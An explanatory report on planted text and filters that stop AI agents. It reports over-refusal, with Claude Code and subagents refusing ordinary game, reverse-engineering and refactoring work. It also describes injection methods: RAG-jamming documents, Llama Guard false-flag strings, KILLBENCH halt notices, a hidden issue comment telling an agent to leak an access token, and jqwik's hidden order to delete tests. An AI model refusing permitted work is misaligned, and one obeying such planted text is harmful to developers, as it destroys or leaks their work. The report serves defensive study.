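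A block looks different in the logs depending on the provider. Wintermute and colleagues recognised Anthropic's blocks by the stop reason "refusal", OpenAI's by a message about "limited access to this content for safety reasons", and those from xAI, which makes Grok, by a notice that the content violated usage guidelines. A program that checks for only one of these markers will miss the others. Google has a similar filter, but they give no marker for it. They also ran Gemini only in PI, so their results don't cover Google's own coding tools. Cohen's test is another reason for caution about Google, because the API and the chatbot treated the same file differently.

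Providers often claim that a new model refuses harmless work less often than the last. *RefusalBench* (2026), a comparison of 19 models on biology prompts, reports that no shared body of evidence supports these claims for scientific tasks.

### Reverse engineering and games in Claude Code

In the last week of October 2026, programmers began to complain that Claude Code was refusing ordinary work. Some were reverse engineering (working out how a program operates from its finished form), and others were writing games. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) covers both groups, but as far as anyone outside Anthropic can tell, the two kinds of refusal have different causes.

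Addy Osmani, who works at Anthropic, explained the game refusals on 30 October. He wrote that the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt for Opus 5.5 to steer the model away from recreating somebody else's specific game, because using Claude to infringe intellectual property breaks Anthropic's usage policy. Claude is still supposed to help with original games and games in an established genre. Osmani asked people to send him cases in which Claude refused to work on a game that was their own. A screenshot of the supposed wording circulated on X, but he did not confirm it.

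This is a rule in the standing instructions, so the model applies it by its own judgement, without needing a classifier. The rule should stop applying when a developer uses Opus 5.5 through a different harness, as Tom's Hardware suggests. A filter on Anthropic's servers would normally still apply.

Anthropic has given no such explanation for the reverse-engineering refusals. Jarred Walton, a former Tom's Hardware writer, had been running checks on software he was developing himself, without trouble until 31 October. Claude Code then started refusing, and he could continue only after switching to Opus 4.8. Another user triggered the safeguards by asking Opus 5.5 to reverse engineer a product's activation system. That request is less innocent, because people do this to use software without paying. Anthropic restricts some cybersecurity work on its strongest models to approved organisations,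 so a cyber filter is the more likely cause, but Walton suspects a new rule in Claude Code instead.

His switch to an older model doesn't show whether the prompt or the filter caused the refusals. The game rule applies only to Opus 5.5, and a similar rule for reverse engineering might too, but filters can also differ between models. Keeping Opus 5.5 and changing the harness would be more informative. The prompt would be the probable cause if the refusals stopped, and the filter if they continued. The stop reason and its category might also help, but Tom's Hardware quotes neither.

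The users in these cases had asked for the work themselves, so none of the cases involved planted text. An outsider might still be able to exploit the game rule. To apply it, the model has to decide whether a project copies a particular game, based partly on the README file and the comments. A planted line that describes an original puzzle game as a remake of a famous one might make Claude Code decline, though Tom's Hardware reports no attempt of this kind.

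## How reliably has planted text stopped models in experiments?

Most experiments have tested systems simpler than a coding agent, such as a safety filter running alone or a program that answers questions from a collection of documents. Reported stop rates range from zero to above 99%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers counted as a stop and how they delivered the text to the model, so a percentage alone gives little idea of how often planted text would stop a coding agent working in a repository.

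### Making a safety filter reject harmless requests

In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025, first appeared in 2024), Zhang, Xiong and Mao looked for short texts that would make a safeguard reject ordinary requests, including maths problems and programming exercises. Most attacks on safety filters have the opposite aim of getting forbidden material past them.

They put each text in the user's prompt template, the fixed wording that a client program adds to everything its user types. An attacker would have to alter a configuration file on the user's machine, or persuade the user to adopt a doctored template. Write f for the safeguard, which returns 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", m for the user's request, t for the original template and t′ for the altered one. The attack succeeds on a request if

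f(m + t) = 0 and f(m + t′) = 1,

where + means joining two pieces of text. The first condition excludes requests that the safeguard would have rejected anyway. The stop rate is the share of safe requests that the safeguard flags once the planted text is there.

Zhang and colleagues used full access to the internal parameters of Llama Guard 3, a predecessor of the Meta filter that LatchBio tested, to produce texts of about 40 characters that made it flag harmless requests. It flagged 98.8% of these requests with the text at the end, 94.4% with the text at the start and 83.5% with the text at a random point. The original Llama Guard was less vulnerable, with rates of 96.3%, 68.0% and 53.5% for the same positions. Excluding a list of toxic words from the planted text made little difference, as Llama Guard 3 still flagged 97.6% of requests.

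The attack was much less effective on GPT-4o. Texts the researchers found by searching for ones that worked on GPT-4o made it refuse at most 15.5% of requests, and texts carried over from Llama Guard 3 stopped only 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's reasoning protects it, but this is doubtful because GPT-4o doesn't ordinarily write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. The two tests also measured different things, since the Llama Guard test counted a separate filter's verdicts and the GPT-4o test counted the model's own refusals.

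The closest thing to a prompt template in a coding agent is a rule file, which also accompanies every request. A comment in a source file is less like what Zhang and colleagues tested. It usually ends up somewhere in the middle of a long context, so the random-position rates are the relevant ones, and even those are probably too high because the attack worked less well on longer requests. The general questions in the test were typically under 300 characters and the programming exercises often over 1,000, but an agent's context can be hundreds of times as long. The rates might fall less if a provider's filter checks each file separately, but outsiders can't see whether it does.

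Zhang and colleagues also made GPT-3.5 refuse harmless requests by fine-tuning it on tampered examples. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) used tampered training data to make models produce endless output and agents repeat themselves (*Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*). Both attacks require access to the model's training, which someone who plants a comment in a repository doesn't have.

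### Documents that block an answer

Many organisations use retrieval-augmented generation to let a model answer questions from their own documents. The program searches a collection for the passages closest in meaning to the question, then gives the model both the question and the passages. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) added a single document to such a collection to keep the system from answering one particular question. They give the example of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. A missing answer is also harder to challenge than a false one, because there is no claim to check.

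The test used 100 questions from each of two public sets, one based on Wikipedia and the other on web pages. The system normally retrieved five documents per question, so the model still received at least four clean ones. Shafran and colleagues call a question jammed if the system answered it, correctly or not, before they planted the document but not afterwards. They left out questions that the clean system couldn't answer and had GPT-4 Turbo judge whether each response was an answer. This definition suits a question-answering system, but it is broader than refusal because it also counts "I don't know" as a stop.

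One kind of document contained apparent gibberish that an automated search had tuned to a particular system. The system retrieved these documents more than 97% of the time. They kept Mistral 7B, the most resistant model, from answering between 28% and 45% of questions, and Llama 2 7B from answering between 58% and 72%, depending on the question set, the search method and the kind of non-answer the document was designed to produce.

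Another kind contained a plain order to give a stock reply. Orders to reply that the information was missing jammed between 31% and 90% of questions across the small models, while orders to refuse on grounds of safety or accuracy usually jammed fewer. In one setting with Mistral, an order to say the information was missing jammed 82% of questions, compared with 21% for an order to refuse on safety grounds. The missing-information order would probably disrupt a coding agent less, because an agent that believes a file lacks the information it needs will normally look in another file, whereas one that believes the work is unsafe has a reason to stop.

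The tuned documents worked poorly on any model other than the one they were made for. When Shafran and colleagues tried them on eight larger models, the documents jammed between 0% and 13% of questions, with 1% to 8% for GPT-4o and 0% to 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tuning documents directly against larger models worked better, jamming three questions out of ten with GPT-4o mini, three with Gemini 1.5 Flash and one with GPT-4o. Ten questions are too few to establish a rate, since the 95% confidence interval for one success in ten runs from under 1% to about 45%. Shafran and colleagues call their results on larger models inconclusive.

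Rewording the question also defeated most of the tuned documents. The system still retrieved them for well over half of the reworded questions in nearly every setting, but the documents jammed only 2% to 16% of them. This seriously limits the method's use against coding agents, because a developer can describe the same rounding bug in many ways. Retrieving more clean text also weakened the attack. With ten retrieved documents instead of five, the jamming rate fell from 66% to 51% with Llama 2 7B and from 39% to 26% with Vicuna 7B, another small model.

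Shafran and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to ignore instructions in retrieved material. In tests that tried to make Mistral refuse on safety grounds, one training method, StruQ, cut the jamming rate for plain orders from 70% to 25% but raised the rate for tuned gibberish from 25% to 65%. A second method, SecAlign, lowered the rates to 5% and 15%, respectively. Each rate is based on only 20 questions, but the StruQ result suggests that protection against planted instructions may not protect against text that stops a model without instructing it.

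Each of these systems made one attempt at one question, whereas a coding agent makes a series of calls and may continue after a poor response. An agent also usually finds files by name or by searching for a function, rather than by similarity to the developer's request. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a single document can outweigh several clean ones than of how often this would happen in a repository.

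### When the document is about a dangerous subject

Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, tested something closer to the Hades comment. They planted documents in question-answering systems. These documents contained requests for help with dangerous activities, which were meant to trigger the model's safety training and make it refuse an innocent question.

A planted document must meet two conditions to stop the model. The search step must select it as one of the five documents closest to the user's question, which Suo and colleagues call the retrieval condition. Once in the context, it must make the model refuse, which they call the refusal condition. A document can easily meet only one of these. The model will read a document that closely matches the question but contains nothing alarming and still answer, while an alarming document on an unrelated subject won't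 be retrieved.

Suo and colleagues report how often the whole attack succeeded and how often it succeeded once the system had retrieved the document. The two figures are linked by

P(stop) = P(retrieved) × P(stop if retrieved),

which corresponds to the first two of the three conditions of reliability. With GPT-4 and the web-page question set MS MARCO, the system retrieved the planted document for 81% of the questions, and the model then failed to answer 30.4% of those:

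0.81 × 0.304 ≈ 0.246.

The experiment tested eight models on thousands of questions from three sets, again leaving out questions that the clean system couldn't answer. The table gives results for the version with one planted document per question. The first row, calculated from the published rates, is the share of questions for which the system retrieved the document. The other rows give each model's stop rate once the document was in its context.

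| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document retrieved | 100% | 95% | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B | 97% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 2 13B | 91% | 66% | 80% |
| Gemini | 91% | 54% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 72% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 27% | 30% |
| Vicuna 7B | 95% | 50% | 55% |
| Vicuna 13B | 93% | 43% | 54% |
| Vicuna 33B | 65% | 34% | 32% |

Planted text stopped GPT-4 more than twice as often on HotpotQA as on the other sets. HotpotQA questions usually require facts from more than one document, and even without planted text the system failed on 43% of them, compared with 13% in each of the other sets. The remaining questions may have been easier to disrupt. "Sorry, I don't know" also counted as a stop, so some of these failures may have been cases where the model couldn't find the answer rather than safety refusals.

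For comparison, Suo and colleagues planted passages, written by GPT-4, which suggested that the question couldn't be answered. In the same setting, these stopped GPT-4 on only 1.6% of HotpotQA questions, 3.6% of Natural Questions and 2.0% of MS MARCO. Merely inserting an unhelpful document therefore can't account for the rates in the table, at least for GPT-4, which makes the safety explanation more convincing. But the same passages stopped Llama 2 7B on 75% of HotpotQA questions.

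The comparison doesn't show that a dangerous subject is enough by itself to stop a model. Suo and colleagues expected that a model might ignore a dangerous request placed among other passages and answer the user's question, so they added wording that presented the dangerous request as the question to answer, which is prompt injection. Their rates therefore measure how often a model both took the planted request as its task and refused it. In Guzmán Lorenzo's tests in Claude Code, Opus 4.6 dismissed weapons strings in harmless code as dead code or injection, which suggests that getting newer models to take planted text as their task may be harder than getting them to refuse it.

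Unlike the tuned gibberish, these documents still worked when the questions were reworded. After GPT-4 rephrased the HotpotQA questions, the stop rate with GPT-3.5 was 97%, slightly above the original 95%. That makes sense, since the refusal depends on the meaning of the planted text and not on an exact sequence of characters. One document could also block several similar questions. Suo and colleagues used 785 documents to cover 4,232 HotpotQA questions, and GPT-3.5 still failed to answer 92% of the questions. Each of Shafran and colleagues' tuned documents worked for only one question, and the system never retrieved it for any other.

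Using fewer documents lowered the chance of retrieval on the other question sets. On MS MARCO, the shared documents were retrieved for only 43% of the questions, and GPT-4's overall stop rate fell to 19%, although it stopped more often when it received one. An attacker who plants a comment in one file of a large repository has the same difficulty getting the model to read it.

The models are now old (the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions date from June 2023). When a model refused in this test, the user lost one answer. The experiment gave models no chance to notice the odd passage, mention it to the developer and continue the repair, as a coding agent could.

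### Legitimate tasks on the web

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, the experiment closest to a working agent, which tests whether text on a website can stop an AI agent that someone is using to do harm. A text that stopped every agent would score perfectly on such a test but also block legitimate users, so KILLBENCH includes 250 legitimate tasks on simulated websites. An agent running on GPT-5.2 attempted these tasks first without planted text and then with each of four planted texts.

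The four texts were a false system message ordering the agent to halt, a legal notice against automated access, a false policy banner telling the agent it had no permission to help, and a string of mostly meaningless characters. In each run, the text was on the second page the agent visited. The measure was the share of tasks the agent completed.

| Planted text | Tasks completed | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
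|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | – | – |
| False system message | 0.8% | 77.9 | 99% |
| Legal notice | 1.6% | 77.1 | 98% |
| False policy banner | 22.0% | 56.7 | 72% |
| Character string | 48.4% | 30.3 | 38% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that none of the four texts leaves legitimate agents unaffected, and they describe the effect of the first two as denial of service. These are the largest effects on a recent model in any of the experiments. The reported rates for the clean sites and for the character string don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 250, so some tasks were probably left out of the count, but that couldn't account for falls this large.

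An agent may fail a task without stopping work on it, for example by clicking on the wrong thing or misreading a page because the planted text confused it. The same texts stopped some agents that were carrying out harmful tasks, at rates that varied widely between models, but the character string rarely stopped any. The 30-point drop it caused in completed legitimate tasks is more likely to come from confusion than from refusals. Agents completed almost no tasks when they encountered the false system message or the legal notice. Stopping is the more natural explanation for those results, particularly since both texts directly order the agent to stop.

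That order also makes the legal notice's result harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues present the notice as ordinary prose for people and machines alike, meant to show the effect of legal language alone, but it includes a passage addressed specifically to AI systems that tells them to abandon the user's task. The legal threats may have made the order more persuasive, or the order might have worked just as well without them. A real website's terms of use that generally ban bots but contain no such passage could have a much smaller effect.

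KILLBENCH also removes the question of whether the agent reads the text, since every agent that reached the second page received it. Its rates are upper bounds on what the same texts would do on a real site, where an agent might never open the page or might lose part of it when converting the page to text. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent met the false system message in only one task out of five and worked normally in the rest. It would then complete

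0.2 × 0.8% + 0.8 × 78.7% ≈ 63%

of its tasks, a fall of about 16 points instead of 78.

Lee and colleagues ran the legitimate tasks only on GPT-5.2 because of cost, so KILLBENCH does not show how far other models' success rates would have fallen. Each result in the main experiment also comes from a single run. Repeating the runs would probably not do much to raise the success rate of an agent that completed fewer than 2% of its tasks, but other models might behave very differently, as they did on the harmful tasks.

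Lee and colleagues' benchmark does not cover agents that execute code, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect on them. A website's owner has some say over who may use it, so an agent that leaves after reading a notice there may be behaving sensibly. Someone who writes a comment in a library has no comparable say over a developer's work. A web agent that has to leave the site usually can't do its task at all, whereas a coding agent can often close one file and continue with the others. A rule file is more like a website notice because its purpose is to tell agents how to behave in that project. An order to stop might therefore be more effective there than in a comment.

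### Tasks lost in AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of prompt injection, also measures lost work. It gave agents 97 tasks involving email, calendars, bank payments, travel bookings and workplace chat. It planted instructions in the data that the agents' tools returned, and combined tasks with attacker goals to produce 629 test cases.

Besides the attacker's success rate, they report "utility under attack", the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any of the attacker's side effects. They suggest reading it as a measure of robustness to denial of service. Most models scored 10 to 25 percentage points lower under attack than without one.

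These losses come from a planted message instructing the agent to carry out the attacker's task before the user's. An agent that obeyed might send a stranger a security code and never return to its original work. If it finished both tasks, the case would still count against utility because the attacker's task is an unwanted side effect. The 10 to 25 points are therefore a by-product of trying to redirect the agent, and they can't serve as a stop rate for text meant only to halt it. Such text could work better, since it only has to end the work, or worse, if a model is more likely to reject a bare order to stop than an extra task.

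Debenedetti and colleagues found that models which completed more tasks under normal conditions also tended to complete more under attack. But more capable models also carried out the attacker's task more often, partly because weaker models often tried it and failed. A low success rate for the attacker can therefore be a sign that the model is incompetent. Similarly, planted text meant to stop an agent could appear to have little effect because the agent rarely finishes its tasks anyway. This is one reason to report the agent's performance on clean material alongside the result, as KILLBENCH does with its clean rate of 78.7%.

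### What is missing for coding agents

None of these experiments put halting text in a repository, gave a current coding agent ordinary work there and counted how often it stopped. The closest is *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used planted text to slow down the safety checks of several agents, including the coding agent OpenHands. That attack delays agents rather than making them refuse.

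The tests inside Claude Code are too small to show how reliably planted text stops the model. Cohen does not report the number of runs, and Guzmán Lorenzo's tests on harmless code included only seven, none of which stopped. If each run independently had the same chance p of stopping, the chance of seeing no stops in seven runs would be (1 − p)^7, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.35. The result therefore rules out a text that stops this model most of the time, but not one that stops it in a quarter of runs. Ruling out a stop rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 runs without a stop.

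## Can a filter outside the model stop the work over a single word?

Estimating how often a text stops a model takes dozens of runs, because the model may react differently each time. A program that searches a request for a fixed string is much easier to test. If w is the string and x the text of the request, the rule is

stop(x) = 1 if x contains w, and 0 otherwise.

The filter makes its decision without a model, so the same request gives the same result until somebody changes the rule. Zhou and colleagues call such checks rule-based guardrails, and describe them as fast and predictable but unable to reason about context. A search for a program's name will match a bug report or a joke that mentions it, as well as the program's own output. Unlike the refusal test string, an ordinary word or file name can easily appear by accident.

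Because the filter responds the same way every time, the trigger is easy to find. A developer can split the suspect text in two, check which half still causes the stop, and repeat. For 1,000 commit messages, the short descriptions that programmers attach to their changes, this takes about ten tests. If the text stopped only three runs in ten, the developer would need nine runs of one half without a stop to be fairly sure that it was harmless (0.7^9 ≈ 0.04), and the search could take 90 runs. Once the operator knows the string, deleting the filter's rule is much simpler than retraining a model.

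### HERMES.md in a commit message

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their Claude allowance in other companies' harnesses, starting with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The Indian Express's *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy charging extra* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, as saying that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". People could still use OpenClaw with Claude by paying for separately billed "extra usage" or using an API key. To enforce the policy, Anthropic had to recognise which requests came from these harnesses.

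The first complaints came from people running OpenClaw through Claude Code's command line, which they believed Anthropic allowed. Neas reports in *Anthropic Broke My OpenClaw Stack. GPT 5.4 Put It Back Together* that Cherny said on 6 April that the blocking was unintentional and "likely an overactive abuse classifier". Neas suspected that the check reacted to the instructions OpenClaw added to each request, because a plain call to Claude Code seemed to work.

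On 25 April, a GitHub user called sasha-id reported that Claude Code had spent $200.98 on extra usage while 86% of the weekly allowance remained. The user traced the charges to commit messages containing "HERMES.md". Hermes is another agent program, similar to OpenClaw. Arthur's *When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision* lists the variants that had no effect: the same name in lower case, "HERMES.txt", "AGENTS.md", and an actual file called HERMES.md in a repository whose commit message didn't mention it. This is strong evidence of character matching, because capitalization would be unlikely to change a model's judgment of whether a request came from Hermes.

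Anthropic confirmed this case. Thariq of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as trq_, called it a bug and promised everyone affected a full refund, plus credits equal to their monthly subscription. Someone replying to the post quoted an explanation, apparently also his, attributing the bug to the detection of third-party harnesses and "how we pull git status into the system prompt". Anthropic's support service had earlier refused compensation for what it called "technical errors that result in incorrect billing routing".

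### From the commit to the bill

Anthropic's explanation accounts for how a commit message could affect an unrelated request. Some of the later steps are inference.

1. A programmer writes the message, and Git, the system that records a project's changes, stores it in the repository's history. Anyone who copies the full repository gets the message too.
2. A developer starts Claude Code there and types a request. The harness adds information from Git, including recent commit messages, to the system prompt. The model doesn't have to open a file.
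3. The check searches the assembled request, finds the name and wrongly concludes that a third-party harness sent it. Arthur places this check on Anthropic's servers, which is likely but unconfirmed.
4. The billing system charges the request to extra usage instead of the subscription. If the account has no extra usage left, the server returns an error and the work stops.

The last step would explain why some people saw a charge and others saw an error, since the same billing decision could lead to either, depending on the account balance.

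Like text in a rule file, a recent commit message would enter every new session in the repository, whatever the task. It would probably keep doing so until enough newer commits replaced it in the list of recent commits, or until somebody rewrote the history.

### The OpenClaw reports

At the end of April, the developer Theo Browne posted on X that Claude Code refused requests or charged extra when a recent commit mentioned OpenClaw in JSON, a common data format. *Claude Code's OpenClaw Tax, Cursor Ships an SDK & Zig Goes Anti-AI* (2026) summarises the post, which included a screenshot and described an otherwise empty repository. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the reported behaviour an "alignment failure". His comment publicised the claim without adding evidence, and his company competes with Anthropic and had hired OpenClaw's creator.

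A user on Hacker News then published a test that anyone could repeat. The test used a new repository with one empty file and a commit message containing a JSON fragment whose schema name began with "openclaw.". When the user started Claude Code and entered "hi", it disconnected immediately, and the account's session usage rose to 100%. Neither the prompt nor the empty file could plausibly have caused this, but the user didn't report running the same test with a different commit message.

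Other people in the thread got mixed results. One got the same error that HERMES.md produced, that the account had no extra usage left, but saw no jump in session usage. Another at first thought nothing had happened, then found the single prompt had cost $0.20 in extra usage. At least two couldn't reproduce the problem, and one of them suggested that Anthropic had switched it off or that it wasn't always active. Since the $0.20 charge was easy to miss, a normal-looking reply doesn't rule out the fault unless the user also checked the bill.

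The error and the charge both fit the path described for HERMES.md. The jump to 100% does not, because moving a request to extra usage should not affect the session allowance. The jump may have been a separate fault or a coincidence. If the commit message did cause it, the effect would have extended well beyond one repository, since someone with no session allowance left can't use the subscription on any project until the allowance resets.

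In *I tried to reproduce the OpenClaw case in Claude Code*, Torchia describes a more careful test, which he ran on 1 May with version 2.1.126. He tried eight commits, varying the spelling of the name and once putting it in the body of the message instead of the first line. All eight went through without a refusal or a visible charge. He withdrew an earlier post claiming that Claude Code refused commits containing the name.

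His result is good evidence against that general claim but doesn't settle Browne's. None of the eight variants Torchia lists contains the JSON fragment, and the HERMES.md case shows how much the exact characters can matter. Torchia also acknowledges that Anthropic might have changed something after the first reports, or that the behaviour might depend on the account, plan or region. A better test would have been to run the fragment and a harmless substitute on the same account, checking the bill after each run. Running that test now would reveal little about April, because Anthropic can change a rule on its servers without a new version of Claude Code.

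Anthropic's explanation and refunds concerned HERMES.md. The OpenClaw problem probably had the same cause, given the timing and the matching error message, and Arthur treats the two as one fault. However, the evidence for OpenClaw consists of user reports.

Several people on Hacker News saw that a project could use such a string to keep Claude Code out. One thought it would work anywhere in the prompt, including in a web page that Claude reads during research, but offered no test of this. The closest evidence is a report from a user whose chat ended, with the usage limit reached, after they gave Claude a link to OpenClaw's website, though they accepted that this could have been a coincidence. Another person had used Claude Code to manage an OpenClaw installation for weeks without trouble, so mentioning the name in ordinary work was evidently not always enough to stop it.

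### When the model interprets a fixed warning

Arthur groups these two cases with a third, which works differently. According to a GitHub issue from 16 April, Claude Code was attaching a reminder to every file that the model read. The reminder told the model to consider whether the file was malware, then said it "MUST refuse to improve or augment the code". Subagents running on Opus 4.7 refused about half the time on an ordinary job, restructuring a server program written in Rust. Some explained that the instruction made no exception for harmless code. The main agent usually took the instruction to apply only to malware and carried on.

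The reminder came with every file, whatever the file contained, so Arthur is wrong to call this another case of string matching. The results varied because the models interpreted the same ambiguous sentence differently. A developer who removed half the files to find the cause would get misleading answers, since a run could succeed by luck with the reminder still in place.

The case also shows that an operator's fix may not last. Cherny had closed an earlier report of the same problem, commenting that version 2.1.92 fixed it, but the issue's author could reproduce it in version 2.1.111.

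### Blocked names in ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". It would begin a reply, then stop at the name with a message that it was unable to produce a response. A few other names had the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had invented accusations against both men, and Hood had threatened to sue, so OpenAI probably blocked their names to keep it from happening again.

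OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake, and ChatGPT could write it again within days. The names Hood and Turley were still blocked at that point. Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards pointed out that a website's owner could put a blocked name on a page to prevent ChatGPT from processing the page.

That use would have depended on the model repeating the name, because the check seems to have acted on ChatGPT's output. The HERMES.md check acted on the request, so the model's behaviour made no difference. An output check would affect a coding agent mainly when the agent had to reproduce a file that contained the name, for example in a copyright notice. An agent that changed only the faulty line might never write the name.

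### Blocked words in GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot began as a tool that suggested the next lines of code while a programmer typed. If the surrounding code or the suggestion contained a blocked word, Copilot offered nothing. In 2021, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found the list of about 1,170 blocked words in the Copilot extension. GitHub had stored them as hashes, numbers calculated from the words, to keep people from reading the list. Dolan-Gavitt recovered nearly all the words by hashing likely ones and looking for matches.

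Most of the words were slurs, but GitHub had also added the name of a function from the video game *Quake III Arena* after programmers showed that Copilot would reproduce the game's code almost word for word. Blocking the name was a quick way to prevent that, but it also affected anyone who used the name for their own code.

GitHub seems to have kept blocking words after the discovery. In 2023, developers were complaining on its forum that Copilot's suggestions stopped near the word "gender", a common database field name. GitHub didn't publish its list, so it is hard to tell when, or whether, each block ended. The blocks were less disruptive than they would be for a coding agent, because the programmer lost only a suggestion and could keep typing.

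### Reserved markers in ordinary files

A string can also stop a tool when no rule prohibits its subject. Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer splits it into short units called tokens. Some tokens are reserved for control, such as marking the end of a document. If a file contains the written form of a control token, the tokenizer must treat it as either ordinary text or a control signal.

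OpenAI's open-source tokenizer library, tiktoken, returns an error by default when text contains a control marker, so that outside text can't pass for a control signal unnoticed. A coding tool that used the library to measure a file's length, and neither changed the default nor handled the error, would fail before it sent anything to a model. This could happen with a harmless file, such as a manual that explains how language models work. The tool's developer can prevent the failure by changing one setting so that the library treats the marker as plain text. The error message identifies the marker, so this is among the easiest of these faults to diagnose.

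### Slowing the check down

A guardrail that uses a language model can judge context better than a word list can, but planted text can slow it down. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, delays grew by a factor of up to 148 in a system of several cooperating agents and up to 36 in the coding agent OpenHands.

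## How does planted text reach a coding assistant, and how common is it?

Almost anything a coding agent reads can contain text from outsiders. Text deliberately addressed to AI agents is still rare, though, and very little of what researchers have counted is meant to stop the agents. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports the first large-scale count on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. It found about 16 hidden texts aimed at AI in every million issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments.

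### Routes through a repository

Lee and colleagues studied how outside text enters the context of eight coding agents. Besides rule files, the contents of ordinary files and directory listings could reach the model in all eight. Some agents first required user approval or a tool call, but three took in file contents without either. An agent may add a file to the context just because the user is viewing it. Directory listings contain file names, so a sentence planted in a file name can reach the model even if the agent never opens the file. A commit message can also reach the model without the agent opening anything, as in the HERMES.md case.

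All eight agents also passed along the descriptions of add-on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking outside software to an agent. An outsider can plant a file in a project without access to the main project itself. A project can include another team's code as a Git submodule, a link to a separate repository, and whoever controls that repository controls the text in it.

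On GitHub, a project's maintainers write its README, the page that introduces the project, and visitors' agents read it. Issues can be opened by anyone with an account, and the maintainers' own agents read them to label them, look for duplicates or attempt a fix. When an agent runs on every new issue, the probability that it reads the planted text, P(read), is close to 1, and the person planting the text doesn't have to guess which file a task will involve.

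The text can also be hidden from the maintainers. GitHub never displays HTML comments, which are notes marked off in a page's source, but most agents receive the raw text, including the comments. Nakibly and Babo describe an issue in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The issue looked like an ordinary report about special characters in an API key, but a hidden comment contained instructions for the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy an access token to a place where later steps might reveal it.

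Third-party packages add text to a coding agent's context whenever the agent runs a command. *Protestware for coding agents* (2026), a blog post about the jqwik case below, gives as examples error messages, deprecation warnings, package descriptions, and comments in source code copied into a team's own project.

Some text on these routes never reaches the model. An agent that searches for a function may receive only the matching lines, and one that filters a test log for failures drops everything else. Some scanners pass only the beginning of a file to a model, and the analysis that Schneier reprinted describes these scanners as the apparent target of the Hades comment.

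### What gets lost on the way from a web page

Seven of the eight agents that Lee and colleagues studied could read text from the web through a search, a page-fetching tool or a browser. All of these routes notified the user, unlike most of the rule-file injections.

A page usually passes through several steps before it reaches the model. The agent picks an address, and the tool either downloads the page or uses a cached copy. The tool converts the page to plain text or Markdown, and in some tools a second model then summarises that text or extracts an answer from it. Only the resulting text enters the model's context.

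An old cached copy of a page lacks any text planted after it was saved, as Kingsbury found with the refusal test string. Conversion can remove page headers, comments and hidden elements, or change individual characters. A summary may leave out a sentence unrelated to the question. These losses matter more for a fixed string, which has to arrive unchanged, than for a written notice, whose meaning can survive a paraphrase. If the planted text stops the model that writes the summary, the main agent may receive only an error and can try another page.

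Sites have also begun to publish files written for agents, called llms.txt and llms-full.txt, which are already plain text, so conversion should remove little. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) describes a test in which documentation pointed to a package name that nobody had registered. The researchers registered it, and in less than an hour a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company contacted their server. They weren't trying to stop the agent, but an unregistered name like this would also let an outsider supply halting text through a trusted company's documentation without changing its website.

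### How one text becomes many

GitHub lets a project write a template for issues and pull requests, and copies it into each new one. If the template contains a hidden sentence for AI agents, so does everything people file with it. In the GitHub census, 7,890 (60%) of the 13,141 items that two AI classifiers had picked out contained only template text. Deleting the sentence from the template would not remove it from the issues and pull requests that already contain it.

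Forks, which are copies of whole repositories, spread text in a similar way. Nakibly and Babo checked the READMEs of 250,000 newly created repositories, forks included, and found three distinct defensive texts in 14 repositories. Automatically generated lists also spread text. Some READMEs contained a well-known hidden jailbreak, a text meant to make a model ignore its rules, only because software had compiled those READMEs from other projects' descriptions.

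A package update can reach more people than either. The author changes one file, and every project that installs the new version receives the text, often through a service such as Dependabot, which proposes updates automatically.

### The jqwik release

On 25 May 2026, the German developer Johannes Link released version 1.10.0 of jqwik, a library that tests Java code with many automatically generated inputs. The new version printed an order to disregard previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code, followed by a control sequence that makes a terminal erase the current line. A person watching the tests run in a terminal therefore didn't see the order. It remained in build logs, the test panels of code editors and the output that a harness passes to a model, where the control sequence has no effect.

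If the invoicing program from the first example used jqwik, the agent would see the order in the output of its first test run, before opening any files. *Protestware for coding agents* reproduces a sample log in which the order appears just before the results summary, so even an agent that read only the end of the log would probably see it.

Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, noticed the line two days after the release, in an update that Dependabot had proposed. He decompiled the package, confirmed that it matched the published source and opened an issue. He reported that Anthropic's Claude had identified the order and ignored it, but that a less robust agent might obey it. TechSpot quotes his objections that the order had no qualifications, no way to opt out and no request to warn the user first, and that it would harm the person whose work the agent destroyed. He did not object to Link's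 wish to keep agents away.

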